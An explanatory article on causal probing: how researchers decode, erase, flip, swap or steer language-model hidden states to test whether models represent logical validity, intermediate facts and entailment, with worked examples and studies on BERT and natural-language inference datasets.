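# Do language models represent logical structure internally? The evidence from causal probing

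## What it means for a language model to represent logical structure

Causal probing is a method for finding out what a language model computes while producing an answer. Researchers look for a property of the input in the model's internal states, change it there, and check whether the output changes accordingly. Early work mostly concerned grammar. Applied to logic, the method bears on a long-running dispute about whether anything inside a neural network corresponds to the logic of an argument when the network draws a correct conclusion from premises.

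### Tokens, layers, hidden states and probes

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text one token at a time. Tokens are often whole words and sometimes fragments. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer recomputes every token's list, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. This mixing step, called attention, gives each earlier token a weight and adds up the weighted contributions, so the computation at a verb can draw on a subject many words back. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

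A hidden state is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. In Chameleon-7B, a model with about seven billion trained parameters, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, according to *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026). A problem of fifty tokens therefore produces about 200,000 numbers at each layer, none of them labeled. Researchers can read all of these numbers and can also overwrite them partway through the computation, far more precisely than neuroscientists can change activity in a brain.

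A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a model's hidden states, without changing the model. To probe for grammatical number, for example, researchers label the subject of each sentence in a collection as singular or plural, record the hidden states at some layer, and train the classifier on part of the collection. If it labels the remaining sentences correctly, the property is decodable at that layer. The most common kind of probe is linear and computes σ(w · h + b), where h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights (one for each number in h), b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the further h lies along it, the higher the probability.

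### One argument, three levels of structure

Suppose we have two facts, that Fiona is kind and that she is smart, and two rules, that kind and smart people are cold and that cold people are green. We can infer that Fiona is cold, and then that she is green. The two rules come from ProofWriter, a collection of deduction exercises that *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) uses to study reasoning. In the paper's version, Fiona's coldness is a given fact, while here it must be inferred.

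The coarsest piece of logical structure a model could represent is the verdict, meaning whether an argument is valid. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, and an argument is valid if its premises entail its conclusion. The Fiona argument is valid, but it would not be without the premise "Fiona is smart". Validity differs from plausibility, which is how believable a statement is given general knowledge, regardless of the argument for it. The Fiona argument is valid even though nobody is actually green, while "Fiona owns a phone" is plausible but does not follow from the premises.

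"Fiona is cold" is an intermediate fact. The premises don't state it, but anyone who works through the argument has to derive it. A model could skip this step, for instance by answering yes whenever some rule ends in the word the question asks about.

Finally, logical structure includes how the steps depend on each other. "Green" depends on "cold", which depends on "kind" and "smart" together. Arrows from each premise to the conclusions drawn from it form a proof graph, a directed graph without cycles. Zhong and colleagues train probes to recover such graphs.

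Small changes to the premises pull the levels apart:

| Premises | Does "Fiona is green" follow? | Does "Fiona is cold" follow? | What "green" rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Yes | Yes | "cold" |
| Without "Fiona is smart" | No | No | nothing |
| "Young" in place of "cold" in both rules | Yes | No | "young" |
| "Kind people are green" in place of "cold people are green" | Yes | Yes | "kind" |

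The bottom row matters most for experiments. It has the same verdict and intermediate fact as the original, but the verdict no longer depends on that fact. Suppose an experimenter changes the hidden states so that they encode "Fiona is not cold". In the original argument, "green" is then unsupported, and a model that follows the logic should stop drawing that conclusion. In the variant, "green" depends on kindness instead, so the answer should not change. The same intervention should therefore have different effects on two problems with the same correct answer.

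### Evidence from correct answers

The strongest models can clearly produce valid reasoning. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Nobody could find such a proof by guessing, but the check covers only the finished lines, and many different computations could have produced them.

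A much smaller experiment shows that this is a practical problem. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained the same two-layer network four times from different random starts. It had to pick the verb form that agrees with the subject of a sentence, with up to three distracting nouns in between. All four runs scored between 99.2% and 99.4%, whatever the number of distractors. The researchers then blocked only the link through which attention carries information from the subject to the verb in the last layer. Accuracy fell to chance in three runs but not in the fourth, so that network must have had another route to the answer.

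Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare relying on outputs alone to behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain people by stimulus and response without reference to mental states. They think the study of neural networks should move past it, as psychology did. By contrast, Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, judge "under-the-hood" methods too fragile for studying whether models have anything like beliefs or intentions. They want interpretation grounded in severe tests of behaviour across many contexts, with internal tools in support.

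The objection that the tools are fragile is serious, and only tests of the tools themselves can answer it. Varied behavioural tests are also useful. For example, dropping "Fiona is smart" would expose the shortcut of matching the question to the end of a rule. Still, blocking one link distinguished the four runs, which varying the number of distractors failed to do. A better behavioural test might also have distinguished them, but designing it would have required knowing what to look for.

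### Evidence from probes

Suppose a linear probe reads a model's hidden states for thousands of arguments like Fiona's and predicts almost perfectly which are valid. Concluding from this that the model represents validity requires an assumption. Davies and Khakzar state its strong form, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. Millière describes two other possible explanations for the probe's success.

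One possible explanation for a probe's success is that the probe worked out the property itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanies a paper of almost the same name, points out that a neural network can learn to label a camera's pictures, but nobody concludes from this that the camera has learned to classify images. This problem is especially serious for logic, because if the hidden states preserve the wording of the premises, a powerful enough probe could carry out the deduction itself. Its success would then not show whether the model had done so.

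The paper in question, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, offers a way to gauge the danger. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, so that "the" might always be 10 and "cat" always 37. The model cannot have learned these labels in training. A probe that predicts them has memorised which word goes with which number. Hewitt and Liang set such a task beside a real one, naming the part of speech of each word, and ran both on hidden states from ELMo, an early language model:

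| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

On the real task the two probes are indistinguishable. But the neural network learns arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. (Hewitt and Liang call the gap "selectivity". In causal probing the same word means how far an intervention leaves other properties unchanged.)

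A related check is to shuffle the correct labels among the examples. When Zhong and colleagues did this with their proof graphs, their probes' performance collapsed almost entirely. This rules out a scoring procedure that gives high scores whatever the labels, but not the possibility that the probe does the reasoning itself. Shuffled labels follow no rule that carries over to new problems, so even a very powerful probe would fail to predict them there. Better evidence against that possibility is that the probes were about as simple as linear probes can be, and that they did far better than probes that saw each statement without the surrounding premises, or only counts of the words in it.

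A probe can perform worse than a baseline that has no access to hidden states. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a probe designed to detect an intermediate step in the hidden states of a model that chose competently between two actions. The probe scored 0.020 on the test problems, while a baseline that used only seven features of the text and the model's visible choice scored 0.195. Null results from probes are as hard to interpret as positive ones, and this one does not prove that the representation was absent, since a follow-up traced part of the failure to a flaw in the probe's design.

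A probe can also succeed when the information is present but the model doesn't use it. Causal probing began as a response to this possibility. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information about grammatical properties from the hidden states of the language model BERT and measured how well it still predicted words. A probe could tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%.

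Researchers have since found the same gap between what can be decoded from a network and what the network uses in many settings. In their main experiment, Sharma and colleagues trained small networks on nested brackets, such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Nesting depth could be decoded, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy in this experiment. Blocking attention to the matching bracket reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random attention link reduced it by 1.4. However, interventions inside the attention mechanism indicated that the directions encoding depth help determine where attention goes, so it would be too strong to call depth unused.

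Larger models also show, to varying degrees, a gap between what a probe can decode and what affects the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models encode which broader category a concept belongs to. In two Llama models, the relation was decodable and changing it shifted the predicted words. In Qwen3 14B, it was often about as decodable, but the directions encoding it only weakly affected the output. In Chameleon-7B, a probe succeeded across layers 0 to 15, while an intervention had its largest effect at layer 5. The probe's accuracy alone would not have identified that layer or shown whether intervening there would work.

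### The strong sense of "represents"

These cases call for a stricter standard than decodability. A model represents a logical property in the strong sense if three conditions hold:

1. The property is decodable from the hidden states.
2. Changing it there changes the output as logic predicts.
3. The change in output is specific to that property.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) argues for a requirement like the second condition. In its experiment on Google's Gemma, a probe could read out a condition relevant to a decision, but pushing the hidden states along the corresponding direction did not control the model's choice. The paper treats sensitivity in behaviour, readability by a probe and causal control as separate standards of evidence, and requires causal control for claims about mechanism.

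To show that a model represents logical structure, an intervention on its hidden states must produce the specific answers that follow logically from the change. Researchers can erase a property, overwrite it with another value or swap in a hidden state from a different input, but most such operations will make a model worse at something, so a changed output is not enough. If the hidden states now encode "Fiona is not cold", the model should stop concluding "Fiona is green" in the original argument but still conclude it in the variant where kind people are green. A model that starts to answer at random in both fails the test, however large the effect.

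An intervention is specific if other disturbances of the same size don't have the same effect and if it leaves other properties unchanged. In the amnesic experiments, Elazar and colleagues removed fine-grained parts of speech, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 12%. Removing an equal number of random directions lowered it to 56%, so much of the damage had nothing to do with grammar. Leaving other properties unchanged means that a change to "Fiona is cold" should not affect "Fiona is kind", and a change to validity should not work by making the conclusion more believable. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) quantifies these requirements with one score for completeness (how fully an intervention changes its target) and another for selectivity.

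A model can fail this standard and still use the property. If it stores "Fiona is cold" in two places and the experimenter changes only one, the model may still get its answer from the other. Passing is not conclusive either. Davies and Khakzar point out that when interventions on two different properties have the same effect on behaviour, the result doesn't show which property the model relies on. The strength of an experiment on validity therefore depends on which rival properties it rules out, most importantly plausibility.

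## How a hidden state is erased, flipped, swapped or steered

Every causal-probing technique replaces a hidden state h with an altered state h′, from which the remaining layers compute an answer. Canby and colleagues write do(Z = z′) for an intervention that makes the state encode a new value z′ of a property Z, and do(Z = 0) for one that deletes Z. Techniques differ in how they compute h′ from h, and can give different answers on the same hidden state.

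### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the hidden state for an argument has only two numbers, h = (2, 1). The first encodes validity and is positive for valid arguments and negative for invalid ones. The second encodes how believable the conclusion is. The rest of the model computes the score h1 + 0.5 h2 and outputs "valid" if the score is positive. Another argument, which is invalid but has a very believable conclusion, has the state (−1.5, 3).

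| Intervention on (2, 1) | New state | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2.5 | valid |
| Erase the first number | (0, 1) | 0.5 | valid |
| Flip the sign of the first number | (−2, 1) | −1.5 | invalid |
| Swap in the first number of (−1.5, 3) | (−1.5, 1) | −1.0 | invalid |
| Swap in all of (−1.5, 3) | (−1.5, 3) | 0 | undecided |

Erasing validity leaves the answer unchanged, but flipping it reverses the answer. An experimenter who only erased validity and looked only at answers might conclude that this model ignores it, although validity supplied 2 of the original 2.5 points. Swapping in the whole state brings in the believable conclusion along with the invalidity, and their effects cancel out.

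### Erasing a property

The best-known erasure technique is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced to remove information such as gender from text representations. It needs a set of hidden states labelled with the property, and it works in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier with weights w to predict the property.
2. Subtract from every hidden state its component along w: h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w. Now w · h′ = 0 for every input, so this classifier has nothing left to go on. (The vectors for which w · h = 0 form the classifier's null space.)
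3. Train a new classifier on the altered states, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

In the example, w is (1, 0) and one round is enough. Real models need more because many directions carry partial information about the same property. *Null It Out* used 35 rounds on word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers for individual words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network's accuracy was still 85.0%. "Erased" therefore means only that linear classifiers fail. The later layers of a language model are not linear and may still use what remains. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) write in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* that this is probably why BERT's later layers could often recover properties that Elazar and colleagues had removed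 from early ones.

INLP can also delete too much, since for a two-valued property each round removes one more dimension. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, developed RLACE, which limits the damage by fixing in advance the number k of directions to delete. It sets up a contest between a classifier with weights θ and a projection P:

min over θ, max over P: Σ ℓ(yₙ, θ · Pxₙ)

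Here xₙ is a hidden state, yₙ its label and ℓ the classifier's error. The algorithm alternates between adjusting θ to lower the error and adjusting P to raise it. Searching over projections directly is difficult because a blend of two projections is usually not a projection, so RLACE searches a larger set that includes the blends. The researchers recommend the smallest k that maximises the error.

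For linear regression, INLP provably does not find the smallest set of directions whose removal makes every linear predictor useless. It first removes the direction of the best predictor, and that predictor corrects for correlations among the numbers in the state. Removing the direction of the covariance between states and labels instead would be enough in one step. Mean projection similarly removes only the direction between the average states of the two classes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that hides a property from all linear classifiers. Unlike INLP's change, this one is generally not a perpendicular projection.

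Researchers usually take a drop in performance after erasure as evidence that the model used the property. Another drawback of erasure for studying logic is that researchers often can't predict which answer the model should give afterwards. If we delete all information about whether Fiona is cold, the state encodes neither "cold" nor "not cold", so it is unclear what a model that follows the rules should say about "green". Zero may also not be neutral. If valid arguments averaged 5 on the first axis and invalid ones 1, erasure would set every state's value on that axis to 0, which later layers might treat as strongly invalid.

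### Flipping a property with linear classifiers

AlterRep, from Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, starts from the directions that INLP finds but reverses them instead of deleting them. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be those directions, scaled to length 1, and let h_N be what remains of h without them. Then the state that encodes "no" is

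h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ

and the state that encodes "yes" has a plus sign instead of the minus. Every one of the classifiers now gives the chosen label. With α = 1, a state on the wrong side of a classifier's boundary moves to its mirror image, as in the table. The published experiments used α = 4, which would take our example to (−8, 1) and a score of −7.5.

The experiments tested a grammatical rule in BERT. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love" and should agree with "skater". If BERT follows the rule, changing a hidden state to wrongly encode the verb as inside the clause should make the predicted verb agree with "officers". This intervention raised the probability of the wrong verb form by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect at layer 7 of 12. The opposite intervention lowered that probability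 by at most 2 points, but it started at only 8%. Among sentences that BERT originally got wrong, the decrease reached 16 points.

Like the two versions of the Fiona argument, this design includes cases where the rule predicts no change. The intervention produced no significant change when both nouns were singular or both plural, or when the sentence had no relative clause. Probes could decode the clause boundary at every layer, but only interventions in the middle layers had the predicted effect. The researchers are more cautious about the layers without an effect, because later nonlinear layers may transform the altered state in ways that a linear method misses.

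### Following the gradient of a nonlinear probe

A property may also be encoded in a way that no linear classifier can read. *What if This Modified That?* (2021) trains a probe g that can be any differentiable model, and uses the gradient to find how a small change in each number of h would affect the probe's error. The experimenter picks a target value z′, computes the error L(g(h), z′), and changes h step by step to lower it. This changes the probe's output by design, but the paper warns that if the model's output does not change as well, the probe may itself have been computing the property.

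Davies and colleagues limit how far the state can move by borrowing two techniques for fooling image classifiers. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

h′ = h − ε · sign(∇L)

Each number moves by ε in whichever direction lowers the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps every number within ε of its starting value. The limit matters because large changes do indiscriminate damage. In BERT and the related model RoBERTa, even random changes with ε = 0.3 did considerable harm, so the main experiments used 0.1.

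This flexibility comes with no guarantee that other properties will be preserved. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient, so it moves a number that barely affects the probe as far as the one that affects it most. Suppose a probe for validity in our example has weights (1, 0), and we move against it with ε = 2. The state becomes (0, 1), and the answer stays "valid". If the probe also depends slightly on believability, with weights (1, 0.1), the state becomes (0, −1) and the score becomes −0.5. The answer is now "invalid", entirely because the second number changed.

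### Swapping in a state from another input

An interchange intervention takes the new value from a second run of the model instead of calculating it. The experimenter runs the model on a source input, records a hidden state, and substitutes it for the corresponding state during a run on a base input. In an example from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the base is "The Colosseum is in", the source is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter checks whether the swap makes "Paris" more likely. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that the direction of the swap determines what is tested. Putting a state from a correct run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while replacing a state in a correct run with its corrupted version tests whether the original state is necessary to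 maintain the answer.

A full swap transfers everything the state encodes, including believability in our example. A subspace swap transfers only some directions:

h′ = h_base + Q(h_source − h_base)

where Q keeps the component along the chosen directions and discards the rest. In the table, Q keeps only the first number. The difficulty in a real model is to find the right directions. Distributed alignment search (DAS), from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns them.

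Their introductory example is a tiny network that decides whether two statements are both true. The inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false. The two hidden numbers are the inputs rotated by 20°, and the network answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, transferring the truth value of the first statement should change the answer from "false" to "true". But swapping the first hidden number gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is still "false", because each hidden number mixes both statements. If we undo the rotation, swap the first number and rotate again, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true", because the network stores each statement along its own direction, which spans both neurons.

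DAS needs a causal model of the task, which specifies the intermediate values and how the answer depends on them. For each base and source, the causal model determines the correct answer after the swap. DAS then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent, leaving the network unchanged, so that the network's answers match the causal model's as often as possible. The share that match is the interchange intervention accuracy. In the original version the experimenter sets the number of directions, but Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number as well.

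Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They compared several causal models that all solve the task. When the intermediate values were the two equalities, accuracy in the first layer reached 100%, compared with 60% for the best match found by searching groups of individual neurons. When the intermediate value was the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed near chance (50%). This is good evidence that the network computes the equalities, although these figures come from the same swaps that DAS trained on.

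A learned subspace also needs a control, because the search for one can partly succeed even on an untrained network. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, it failed on small ones but had some success once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) examines another problem, which is that a subspace swap can work through a pathway the model normally doesn't use.

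### Adding a steering vector

Steering needs neither a probe nor a causal model. The experimenter collects hidden states for two sets of inputs, one with the property and one without, and subtracts the averages:

d = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)
h′ = h + αd

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists several variants, including Activation Addition, which uses a single pair of prompts, and Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages the differences over many pairs and adds the average at every token the model generates. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) scales d to length 1 so that α alone sets the strength.

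Steering shifts a state by a set amount, so the result depends on where the state started. With d = (1, 0) and α = −1, our example moves to (1, 1) and remains "valid". With α = −3, it moves to (−1, 1) and becomes "invalid", with a score of −0.5, but a state of (5, 1) would stay "valid" after the same shift. When d is the difference between two averages, it can also include a second property. If the valid arguments in the sample average (2, 2) and the invalid ones (−2, −1), then d is (4, 3), and steering toward validity also makes the conclusion more believable. For experiments on logic, the two sets of inputs should therefore be equally believable.

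The choice of layer and token is another source of error. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often pick by hand the vector with the strongest or most interpretable effect. An effect selected this way tends to look larger than it is unless researchers test the vector on new problems.

### Scoring the change in output

The simplest measure is the share of answers that change, but it misses any effect too small to move the score past the threshold. In the table, erasing validity cuts the score by 80%, from 2.5 to 0.5, but changes no answers. Most researchers therefore also report the logit difference. A logit is the number a model assigns to a possible next token before converting it into a probability, and the difference between the logits for two answers plays the same role as the score in our example. *Is This the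 Subspace You Are Looking for?* uses the fractional decrease in this difference as its main measure, rather than the share of changed answers. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, probabilities can also distort results, because they exaggerate effects near a threshold and suppress effects elsewhere.

However, none of these measures says whether the output changed in the right way. CALM (Competence-based Analysis of Language Models), the framework of Davies and colleagues, compares the model M with a stated causal model G of the task:

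competence = average of S(M(x | do(z)), G(x | do(z)))

Here x is an input, z a setting of the properties, and S a measure of similarity from 0 to 1. The score is high if the model's predictions under intervention match those of G. For the Fiona argument, under G, do(cold = no) removes "green" in the original but not in the variant where kind people are green. CALM adapts interchange intervention accuracy to interventions that don't copy a state from another input. Researchers can therefore test combinations of properties that occur in no example, but such a combination may not correspond to any natural hidden state.

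Davies and colleagues tried this on 14 word-relation tasks, such as completing "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light". Deleting the relation that the task depends on should change all of the model's top predictions, and deleting any of the other 13 should change none. BERT scored 0.381 on average and RoBERTa 0.334, both well above the 1/14 (about 0.07) that a model would score if its predictions changed completely after every intervention. But a model whose predictions never changed would score 13/14 (about 0.93), so an ineffective intervention would look like near-perfect competence. It is safer to report separate scores for the cases where predictions should change and the cases where they shouldn't, or to weight the two equally.

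### Why random directions are needed as a control

A random-direction control repeats the intervention with a random vector of the same length for steering, or with the same number of random directions for erasure. If the effect is just as large, the experiment provides no evidence about the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random deletions hurt the model more than targeted ones in two of three cases with INLP, but in none with mean projection or LEACE.

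A random vector's effect depends on its size. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), a random vector as long as the paper's "anger" vector did not seem to alter the general character of GPT-2-XL's text, but one ten times as long noticeably shifted it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered stories written by the model OLMo, and a random direction alone moved the measured outcome by −6.6 percentage points at one strength. Relative to that control, the probe's vectors moved the outcome by +23.7 and −17.8 points in the two intended directions, so they had a real effect. Without the control, some of the random disturbance would have been mistaken for an effect of the probe's direction.

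One random direction isn't enough as a control. In our example, moving (2, 1) by three units against (0, 1) gives a score of 1.0 and leaves the answer "valid", while moving it three units against (0.6, 0.8) gives −0.5, the same score as steering against validity itself. Using only two dimensions exaggerates the problem, but it also occurs in practice. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that keeping as few as three random directions could preserve a model's full accuracy or leave it far lower, depending on which directions were drawn. By contrast, the AlterRep experiments used ten random subspaces, none of which produced the predicted pattern in the standard-sized BERT.

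Testing random directions, however many, controls only for the general effect of disturbing the hidden state. In a state of 4,096 numbers, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction, so intervening along it barely changes the representation of plausibility. An intervention meant to change validity would therefore have a much larger effect than the random control even if it worked by changing plausibility. Ruling out this explanation requires a separate intervention on plausibility, or problems on which validity and plausibility predict different answers.

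### Interventions without a probe

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, dispense with the probe that most of these techniques need. Their Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI) uses the model's own output instead. The experimenter names the word the model currently prefers, such as "is", and the word it should prefer if the property were different, such as "are". The margin m is the logit of the target word minus that of the current word, and HDMI repeatedly moves the state in the direction that raises it:

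h ← h + α∇m

In the last layer, where most of the experiments take place, the logits are a linear function of h, so the gradient is w_target − w_current, the difference between the two words' output weights. The researchers prove that no other change of the same length raises the margin more. Raising the target word's logit alone can shrink the margin. If the current word's weights point in the same direction and are twice as long, its logit rises faster than the target's. Because the gradient does not depend on h in the last layer, HDMI adds the same vector there to every sentence with the same pair of words, which makes it a steering vector computed from the output weights.

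With HDMI, researchers don't have to train a new probe for every property, and a poor probe can't misdirect the intervention. By Canby and colleagues' measure, HDMI was more reliable than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on most of the grammatical tasks. A second version looks several words ahead, so changing "was" to "were" in "Today, he was upset" also changed the subject, producing "Today, we were upset". This version can fail over longer distances. In one example, "his" became "her", but the sentence still began with "the boy".

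HDMI is less useful for testing whether a model uses a property. It pushes the state in whatever direction changes the answer, so a changed answer is guaranteed and isn't evidence that the model uses the property. In our example the gradient is (1, 0.5), so moving against it lowers both validity and believability. Khorasani and colleagues therefore judge success by separate probes on the altered state instead of the model's output. In the last layer this is still weak evidence of use, because a probe for singular and plural may detect little more than which verb the model is about to choose. A stronger test for logic would apply the margin to an intermediate question, such as whether Fiona is cold, and then measure the effect on "green", which the intervention was not designed to change.

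## Entailment and negation in natural-language inference models

The first causal experiments on logic used natural-language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Researchers concentrated on cases where two variables determine the answer, so they knew in advance what a successful intervention should do.

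### Natural logic

Natural logic derives entailments by replacing words in ordinary sentences, without translating the sentences into formulas. "Ann owns a dog" entails "Ann owns an animal", because every dog is an animal. Negation reverses the direction, so "Ann does not own an animal" entails "Ann does not own a dog", but not the other way round. To judge such a replacement, we need to know which word is more general and whether the rest of the sentence preserves or reverses the direction of entailment.

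*Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) treats a sentence with one word removed as a function f that turns a word into a full sentence. X ⊑ Y means that every X is a Y. The context f is upward monotone if X ⊑ Y implies that f(X) entails f(Y), and downward monotone if X ⊑ Y implies that f(Y) entails f(X). "Not" creates downward monotone contexts, and so does "every" for the noun that follows it, since "every animal sleeps" entails "every dog sleeps".

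| Change from premise to hypothesis | Upward context | Downward context |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to general ("dog" to "animal") | entails | does not entail |
| General to specific ("animal" to "dog") | does not entail | entails |

The premise "The three children are not holding plants" entails the hypothesis "The three children are not holding flowers" because "not" creates a downward-monotone context, where replacing a general term with a more specific one preserves truth. Either deleting "not" from both sentences or swapping the premise and hypothesis removes the entailment, but making both changes restores it.

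This pattern provides a demanding test. Reversing the word relation in a model's hidden states should change "entails" to "does not entail" for some sentence pairs and do the opposite for others, so an intervention that only pushes the model toward one answer would fail on half of the pairs.

### Swapping word relations in BERT

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) built MoNLI, a dataset of 2,678 such pairs, 1,202 of which contain "not". They first tested a version of BERT trained on SNLI, a large collection of ordinary NLI problems. It scored 94.4% on the pairs without negation and 2.2% on those with it, so it almost always answered as if "not" were absent. SNLI contains only 38 examples with negation in both sentences, but adding MNLI, another large collection with about 18,000 such examples, to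 the training data made almost no difference.

The researchers then fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) on some of the negated pairs. Its accuracy rose to 90.0% on negated pairs whose substituted words did not occur in the fine-tuning data, and its accuracy on SNLI barely changed. One explanation is that BERT had learned to find the relation between the two words, then reverse it if the sentences contain "not".

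The researchers looked for the first step by training linear probes on 36 hidden states, from 12 layers at three tokens. The tokens were the two substituted words and a special token at the start of the input, which BERT's final classifier uses to predict the answer. The probes could decode the word relation from 34 of the 36 states and the final answer from 32, so they gave little evidence of where BERT used either.

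Interchange interventions were more informative. For example, the base pair might change "trees" to "elms" in a negated sentence, so that the correct output is "entails", while the source pair changes "pugs" to "dogs". The experimenter replaces the state for "elms" with the state for "dogs". If that state encodes the relation between the two words, BERT's output should switch to "neutral", as it would for a change from specific to general in the negated sentence. If the source pair had the same relation as the base pair, the output should stay the same.

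Geiger and colleagues made about 7 million swaps at one promising location, the third-layer state of the hypothesis word, using every pair of examples in MoNLI. They then searched for groups of examples in which every swap had the predicted effect. The largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸.

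Chance therefore does not explain the groups, but the largest one contains less than 4% of the dataset's examples and only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words. The standard is strict, since one failed swap excludes an example from a group, and the search could have missed larger groups. A more serious problem is that the swap also brings in the identity of the word "dogs", which could explain the successes without any separate representation of the relation.

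Geiger and colleagues tested this possibility in 2023 with distributed alignment search (DAS), again on a BERT fine-tuned for MoNLI. In the ninth-layer state of the special token, they found one subspace that behaved like the word relation and another that behaved like negation. In 100% of cases, swaps in these subspaces gave the answer that the two-step procedure predicts. But a second search split the "relation" subspace into one part for the premise word and one for the hypothesis word, with up to 98% accuracy. The subspace apparently stored the two words, so swapping its contents also swapped the relation between them. In the network that judged whether pairs of objects match, the corresponding split had near-chance accuracy, so the evidence for an abstract relation is much better there.

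### Sentences with several quantifiers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) studies longer chains of reasoning than a single word relation. It uses a dataset called MQNLI, in which each problem is a pair of sentences such as "Every silly professor sells not every book". Each sentence has two quantifiers ("every", "not every", "some" or "no") and may also contain adjectives, an adverb and a negation. Natural logic solves these problems from the bottom up. It compares the nouns and adjectives of the two sentences, combines the results into relations between noun phrases, and then adds the verbs, negations and quantifiers. The intermediate relations form a tree, and each is a possible target for an intervention.

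On new problems, BERT scored 88.5%, while an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary, scored 46.3%. A simpler example shows what a swap should do. The premise "Some happy baker sings" and the hypothesis "No baker sings" contradict each other. "Happy baker" is more specific than "baker". If the swap reverses that relation, the model should answer as it would for "Some baker sings" and "No happy baker sings", which is "neutral".

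For each intermediate relation and each candidate location, they took 1,000 problems that the network answered correctly and swapped hidden states between all pairs of them. The score is the share of problems in the largest group within which every swap had the predicted effect. These are some of the best results for each relation:

| Relation between the two sentences' | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
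| Object noun phrases | 38.3% | 0.7% |
| Negations | 21.4% | 0.7% |
| Object adjectives | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Verb phrases | 11.4% | 0.4% |
| Subject noun phrases | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| Subject nouns | 5.5% | 1.2% |

The best location for the object noun phrases was the fourth-layer state of the adjective in the premise. Probes could decode the same relation at nearly every location Geiger and colleagues considered, but swaps succeeded at only a few. As a control, the LSTM's scores show that the search doesn't find large groups in every network.

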